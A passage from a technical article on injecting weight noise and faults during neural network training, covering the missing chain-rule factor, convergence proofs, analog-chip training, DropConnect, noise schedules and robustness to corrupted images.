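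Murray and Edwards's method does nothing for the output weights of an RBF network, so their claim that the results are "perfectly general" for any training scheme that adjusts weights in small steps was too strong.

### The missing factor

Ho, Leung and Sum (2008) proved in *On Weight-Noise-Injection Training* that training an RBF network with injected weight noise essentially minimises the ordinary mean squared error. The noise therefore adds no fault tolerance.

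One weight is enough to see why. Suppose a unit outputs $a$, the target is $y$ and the faulty weight is $\tilde w = (1+b)w$. The usual implementation calculates the slope of the squared error with respect to the faulty weight and uses it to update $w$. The slope and its average over the noise are

$$-2\bigl(y-(1+b)wa\bigr)a \quad\longrightarrow\quad -2(y-wa)a$$

Because $b$ appears only to the first power, it averages out, leaving the slope of the ordinary error. The noise makes each step less accurate but doesn't change where the steps lead on average.

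The slope with respect to $w$ itself has another factor. By the chain rule, it is multiplied by $d\tilde w/dw = 1+b$:

$$-2(1+b)\bigl(y-(1+b)wa\bigr)a \quad\longrightarrow\quad -2(y-wa)a + 2\sigma^2wa^2$$

Now $(1+b)^2$ appears, which averages $1+\sigma^2$. The result is the slope of $(y-wa)^2 + \sigma^2w^2a^2$, the ordinary error plus the regulariser for multiplicative noise.

With $w$, $a$ and $y$ all equal to 1, a $b$ of 0.1 gives a slope of 0.2 and a $b$ of −0.1 gives −0.2, so the two updates cancel. Including the factor changes the slopes to 0.22 and −0.18. The update that lowers the weight is then slightly larger, so the weight shrinks a little on average.

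In the earlier example with two hidden units, injection without the factor leads to the same fragile weights as ordinary training, 10 and −9. Injection with the factor leads to the best weights for that noise, which reduce the error under noise to about an eighth of what the fragile weights give.

Additive noise has no missing factor, since $\tilde w = w+e$ gives $d\tilde w/dw = 1$. Injecting it into an RBF network is still pointless, because the average error is $(y-wa)^2+\tau^2a^2$ and no choice of output weights can reduce the $\tau^2a^2$ term.

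### Putting the noise on the signal

*Convergence and Objective Functions of Some Fault/Noise-Injection-Based Online Learning Algorithms* (Ho, Leung and Sum, 2010) examined six ways of injecting faults or noise into RBF networks during training. All of them except weight noise added a regulariser to the ordinary error, including random disconnection of weights.

Disconnection works if the training rule updates only the connected weights, which amounts to multiplying the slope by the switch $\beta_j$. The average slope for weight $j$ is then

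$$-2(1-p)\Bigl(y - w_ja_j - (1-p)\sum_{k\ne j}w_ka_k\Bigr)a_j$$

which is exactly the slope of the average error under open faults. If the rule also updated disconnected weights, it would minimise $(y-(1-p)f)^2$. The network would learn to compensate for the average shrinkage but not to reduce the scatter.

Node noise, which multiplies a unit's signal by $1+b$, also adds a regulariser. Applying this factor to the weight would give the same product, since $w\,(1+b)a = (1+b)w\,a$, but it would change the training update. The training rule multiplies the output error by the incoming signal, which is $(1+b)a$ only when the noise is applied to the signal. A designer can therefore make injection work in an RBF network by applying the same random factor to the signal instead of the weight.

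For multilayer networks, *Regularization Effect of Random Node Fault/Noise on Gradient Descent Learning Algorithm* (2021) finds that injecting node faults minimises the intended average error, but injecting additive or multiplicative node noise doesn't. A likely reason is that the slope of an S-shaped unit with output $z$ is $z(1-z)$, so a program that uses the noisy output calculates the wrong slope. If noise raises an output of 0.9 to 0.95, the calculated slope falls from 0.09 to 0.0475. A dead unit has an output of 0, so its calculated slope is 0, which is correct.

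### Why multilayer networks can still gain

The one-weight argument also covers networks with many layers. If $J(w)$ is the ordinary error $E(\tilde w)$ averaged over the noise, its slope is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i} = \left\langle \frac{d\tilde w_i}{dw_i}\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial \tilde w_i}\right\rangle$$

Gradient descent with noisy weights uses only the second factor. For additive noise the first factor is 1, so omitting it has no effect. *Objective functions of online weight noise injection training algorithms for MLPs* (2011) shows that training a multilayer network with additive weight noise minimises the faulty network's error, which includes a regulariser that smooths the output.

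Multiplicative noise multiplies a weight by $1+b$, where $b$ is random. In *A Limitation of Gradient Descent Learning* (2020), Sum, Leung and Ho conclude that a network trained under persistent multiplicative noise is unlikely to reach the intended weights. They support this with simulations of a simple regression problem and handwritten digit recognition. According to them, researchers had assumed for decades that gradient descent with noisy weights minimises the noisy network's average error.

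Expanding the slope of $J$ for small noise shows what is missing. The noise contributes two terms:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_j w_j^2\,\frac{\partial^3E}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j^2} \;+\; \sigma^2 w_i\,\frac{\partial^2E}{\partial w_i^2}$$

Injection without the factor produces only the first. An RBF network's error is quadratic in its output weights, so its third derivatives are zero and none of the regulariser remains. In a multilayer network the third derivatives are generally not zero, so part of the regulariser remains.

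A chain of $k$ linear units, each with one weight, shows how large this part can be. If the input is 1, the output is the product of the weights, and ordinary training with a target of 1 makes that product 1. Injection without the factor makes it $1/(1+\sigma^2)^{k-1}$, while the best value is $1/(1+\sigma^2)^k$. The table gives the mean squared error under noise with $\sigma^2=0.1$.

| Layers | Ordinary training | Injection without the factor | Best possible |
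|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 0.210 | 0.182 | 0.174 |
| 10 | 1.594 | 0.618 | 0.614 |

With two layers, injection achieves about three quarters of the possible improvement, and with ten layers nearly all of it. This is because each weight's update lacks only that weight's own factor, while the noise in all the other layers has its full effect. These proportions won't carry over exactly to real networks, which are nonlinear and have many weights per layer, but the example helps explain why Murray and Edwards saw real gains.

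Very strong noise can change how a network represents information. *Walking Noise* (2022) multiplies a layer's outputs, rather than its weights, by noise during training. In some networks that rescale their signals between layers, noise with a standard deviation of $10^{10}$ in certain layers reduced accuracy on small colour images by no more than 10 points. The noisy signals had split into two clusters, one around zero. This code suits multiplicative noise, because zero stays zero however strong the noise is. It also resembles the on-or-off hidden units that Murray and Edwards predicted.

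### An online rule that includes the penalty

A designer who knows $\sigma^2$ can add the missing term directly instead of drawing random noise. Han, Feng and colleagues (2015), in *Online training and its convergence for faulty networks with multiplicative weight noise*, propose an online algorithm for RBF networks. Following the slope of the average error for example $i$ gives

$$w_j \leftarrow w_j + \mu\Bigl[\bigl(y_i-f(x_i)\bigr)a_j(x_i) - \sigma^2a_j(x_i)^2\,w_j\Bigr]$$

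where the step size $\mu$ absorbs a factor of 2. The last term shrinks each weight in proportion to how active its unit is.

Han and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges with a fixed step size if

$$\mu < \frac{2}{\sigma^2+\max_i\lVert a(x_i)\rVert^2}$$

where $\lVert a(x_i)\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared unit outputs for example $i$. Larger steps can overshoot the minimum by more than the distance they started from. If ten units all output 1 and $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the limit is about 0.2. A network with 1,000 such units would need steps a hundred times smaller.

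With a fixed step size $\mu$, each example keeps pulling the weights towards the values that suit it best, so the weights settle near the optimum rather than exactly at it. Their distance from the optimum shrinks to zero as $\mu$ does. Han and colleagues also analyse step sizes that decrease from one pass through the data to the next. *Convergence analysis on the deterministic mini batch learning* extends the approach to small batches of examples and to weight faults as well as noise. The weights again end up close to those that training on all the data at once would give.

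### Weight decay in the convergence proofs

Ho and colleagues proved in 2008 that injection converges in an RBF network with probability one. The proofs for multilayer networks add weight decay, because without it the weights may grow without limit. For example, the output of a sigmoid unit with a target of 1 approaches 1 but never reaches it, so increasing the weight always reduces the error slightly. Multiplicative noise makes this worse because it perturbs larger weights more, which can make updates larger and more erratic. Weight decay shrinks each weight in proportion to its size, so when a weight is large enough, the decay outweighs a bounded gradient.

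The proof in *Convergence analysis of multiplicative weight noise injection during training* (2010) requires only a positive decay constant for additive noise. For multiplicative noise, the constant must exceed a threshold that rises with the noise variance and the number of hidden units. In *Convergence Analyses on On-Line Weight Noise Injection-Based Training Algorithms for MLPs*, Sum, Leung and Ho (2012) require only a positive constant for both kinds of noise. Their proof also requires step sizes that shrink to zero and have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. A step size of $1/t$ at step $t$ meets these conditions.

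The proofs show that the weights settle where the average update is zero, but not that this is the best point or that it minimises the faulty network's error. Weight decay partly replaces the missing term $\sigma^2w_i\,\partial^2E/\partial w_i^2$, which also shrinks weights wherever the error curves upwards. In an RBF network, where injected multiplicative noise averages out, weight decay provides all the regularisation.

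Weight decay makes weights small but rarely exactly zero. *Weight noise injection-based MLPs with group lasso penalty* therefore penalizes weights in groups, which can push an entire group to zero. The designer can then remove the corresponding unit.

### Learning on an imperfect chip

The missing factor causes trouble when the noise changes from step to step, but training can compensate for a permanent error much more easily. If $b$ is fixed, each update changes the faulty weight $\tilde w$ by $1+b$ times the usual amount, which only alters the step size. Training still reaches the right $\tilde w$ as long as $1+b$ is positive and the steps aren't too large. If $1+b$ is negative, every update moves the faulty weight in the wrong direction. Training can't change an open connection, but it can adjust the other weights to compensate, which partly explains why stuck cells did so much less harm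 during training than afterwards.

The resulting weights suit only the chip they were trained on. Suppose a single weight must produce an output of 1 on a chip where $b = 0.1$. Training sets the stored weight to 0.91. If that weight is copied to a chip where $b = -0.1$, the output is 0.82.

If the noise is redrawn at every step, a chip can't restore the factor $1+b$ because it can't measure $b$ without the exact weight. A designer who knows $\sigma^2$ can add the missing penalty explicitly, as in the online rule above, but the chip then has to calculate the penalty from noisy weights.

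Training also requires the chip to change its weights, which introduces faults that neither of the two models describes. *Dynamic Symmetric Point Tracking* (2026) lists asymmetric updates, noise in reading and writing, and variation between devices and between programming cycles. An update is asymmetric if pulses that raise the conductance have a different effect from pulses that lower it. Suppose an upward pulse adds $0.01(1-w)$ to a weight and a downward pulse subtracts $0.01(1+w)$. At $w = 0.5$, the changes are +0.005 and −0.015, so equal numbers of upward and downward pulses lower the weight. Noisy gradients keep causing pulses in both directions even when the error is at its minimum, and the weight drifts towards zero. *Analog In-memory Training on General Non-ideal Resistive Elements* (2025) proves that plain gradient descent on analog hardware leaves a lasting error caused by the noise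 and the asymmetry.

Designers can move the most sensitive calculations to digital circuits, but this loses some of the energy and time savings that make analog chips attractive. Some designers add a second analog array to suppress noise in the updates.

Another option is to change the learning rule. Backpropagation sends errors backwards through the network's weights, so on such a chip it uses faulty weights in both the forward and backward passes. Dupuis, Renaudineau and colleagues (2026), in *Local learning with imperfect analog synapses*, train each layer of an image network separately, without a backward pass, by rewarding differences between neighbouring positions in the layer's output. Their simulations replay measurements from 1,189 phase-change cells and 1,268 resistive ones, and change each weight with single pulses whose effect the chip doesn't check. On phase-change cells, the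 local rule matched backpropagation with 59 times fewer pulses. On the highly variable resistive cells, its accuracy was 53 percentage points higher than backpropagation's, which suggests that the learning rule can matter as much as the quality of the cells.

### Injected open faults

DropConnect, the training method that disconnects random weights, is the best-known way of injecting open faults. During training, a unit with inputs $x_j$ computes the sum

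$$z = \frac{1}{1-p}\sum_j \beta_j w_j x_j$$

Dividing by $1-p$ corrects for the average shrinkage. Training software normally differentiates the whole expression, so a disconnected weight gets no update and the gradient includes the chain-rule factor.

Most people use DropConnect to improve results on new data. *Dynamic DropConnect* (2025) compares it with ordinary training on several image collections. DropConnect raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points in five comparisons, but methods that drop connections or units sometimes did worse than ordinary training when used with AlexNet, a larger network, on pictures of toys. These networks had all their connections at test time, so the gains are evidence of better generalisation and not of fault tolerance.

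*Drop-Connect as a Fault-Tolerance Approach for RRAM-based Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (2024) uses the method to prepare networks for faulty resistive memory. Ordinary users remove the division by $1-p$ after training because every connection is back in place. On a chip with an open fault rate of $p$, some connections stay broken and the sums still shrink, so the designer should keep the division. Networks with normalisation layers need a similar correction to the weights during training, or the normalisation will adapt to weights of the wrong average size.

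### How much noise to inject

Hardware-aware retraining, such as the method of Rasch and colleagues, usually copies the noise expected on the chip. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, found that stronger noise than this works better. They trained the image network ResNet-18 on small colour images in 100 classes, with random errors scaled to the largest weight in each filter (a group of weights that share an output). The noise is therefore close to additive within a filter, and the missing factor matters much less. The table shows per cent accuracy on new images.

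| Noise in training | No noise in use | 2% noise in use | 5% noise in use | 7% noise in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 77.2 | 56.2 | 47.1 |
| 5% | 78.7 | 77.7 | 70.4 | 56.6 |
| 8% | 77.1 | 76.2 | 71.0 | 61.4 |
| Rising from zero | – | 78.3 | 72.4 | 65.3 |

At 7% noise in use, training with 8% noise gave an accuracy 2 points higher than training with matching noise, which reached 59.4%. The benefit comes from better generalisation. On another data set, matching noise was generally best on the training images, as expected if training minimises the average error at that noise level, and stronger noise was better only on new images. Training with stronger noise is a disadvantage if the chip turns out to be better than expected, since 8% noise in training lowered accuracy on intact weights by 2.3 points.

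In the last row, the noise starts at zero and grows quadratically, with its final strength and the length of the rise chosen for each column. Jacobson and colleagues explain that strong noise early in training drives the weights into flat regions where the gradients are tiny and learning stalls. Murray and Edwards instead reduced the noise as training converged. A rising schedule seems better for fault tolerance, because reducing the noise lets the weights adjust to almost noise-free conditions at the end. Reducing it may, however, help a network to settle.

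Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) can prepare a network for small weight errors better than random noise does. It shifts the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the training error fastest, then uses the gradient at that point. At 2% noise in use, SAM reached 79.1% accuracy, better than any constant level of random noise, but it fell behind at 5%. Simulations of two memory types gave the same ranking. On resistive memory with large errors, accuracy was 65.6% after ordinary training, at most 68.4% with SAM and 74.3% with rising random noise. On a more precise type of flash memory, it was 79.3% after ordinary training, 78.9% with rising random noise and 80.8% with SAM at a rising strength. Training with random noise can therefore slightly reduce accuracy on a chip with small errors.

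### Multiplicative noise against corrupted images

Injection can also prepare a network for damaged inputs. Suppose a pixel of 0.5 becomes 0.55 because of camera noise. Its product with a weight $w$ rises by 10%, just as if the weight had been 10% too large. In general,

$$w(x+\varepsilon) = w\left(1+\frac{\varepsilon}{x}\right)x$$

so an error $\varepsilon$ in a nonzero input $x$ acts like multiplicative weight noise. Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations*, base a training method on this, which they call DAMP. It splits each batch of images into smaller groups, multiplies the weights by different Gaussian factors for each group, and averages the gradients. Training takes about as long as usual.

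Injected weight errors match input errors only loosely because, as Murray and Edwards had pointed out, an error in one input has the same effect on every weight applied to it, while injected weight errors are independent. The results are still good. The table gives the error rates, in per cent, of ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One of the altered test sets, ImageNet-C, contains photographs with added blur, noise, fog and similar defects.

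| Training method | Clean images | ImageNet-C | Average of nine altered test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 23.6 | 61.7 | 76.6 |
| DAMP | 23.8 | 58.6 | 74.2 |
| SAM | 23.2 | 60.2 | 75.8 |
| Adaptive SAM | 22.8 | 58.9 | 74.7 |

Adaptive SAM looks for the most harmful relative changes to the weights, rather than absolute ones. Trinh and colleagues show that this amounts to training against worst-case multiplicative noise. SAM and Adaptive SAM both take twice as long as DAMP for the same number of passes through the data.

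DAMP helped a vision transformer more. After 200 passes with only basic image processing, the error on clean images was 23.8% with DAMP and 28.7% with dropout, though each figure comes from a single run. In tests with smaller images, additive noise was barely better than ordinary training. That fits the formula above, in which an input error changes the product by $w\varepsilon$, in proportion to the weight.

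DAMP may also omit the chain-rule factor. Trinh and colleagues aim to minimise the average loss under noise, but their printed algorithm takes the gradient at the noisy weights and applies it unchanged to the clean ones. The omission may matter little in networks this deep, and DAMP's weight decay partly compensates for it. The experiments corrupt the images rather than the weights, so they do not show how well a network trained with DAMP would tolerate a faulty chip.

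A newer method that injects no weight noise has outperformed DAMP on corrupted images. Early in training, the method in *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the half of the first-layer filters whose outputs change least when an image is corrupted, and replaces the rest with flipped, transposed or shuffled copies of the ones it kept. In the paper's comparison on ImageNet-C, accuracy was 39.2% for ordinary training, 41.4% for DAMP and 42.7% for the new method, or 46.3% with stronger image augmentation. The new method lost more accuracy than DAMP on clean images, where a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75.7% to 74.5%.
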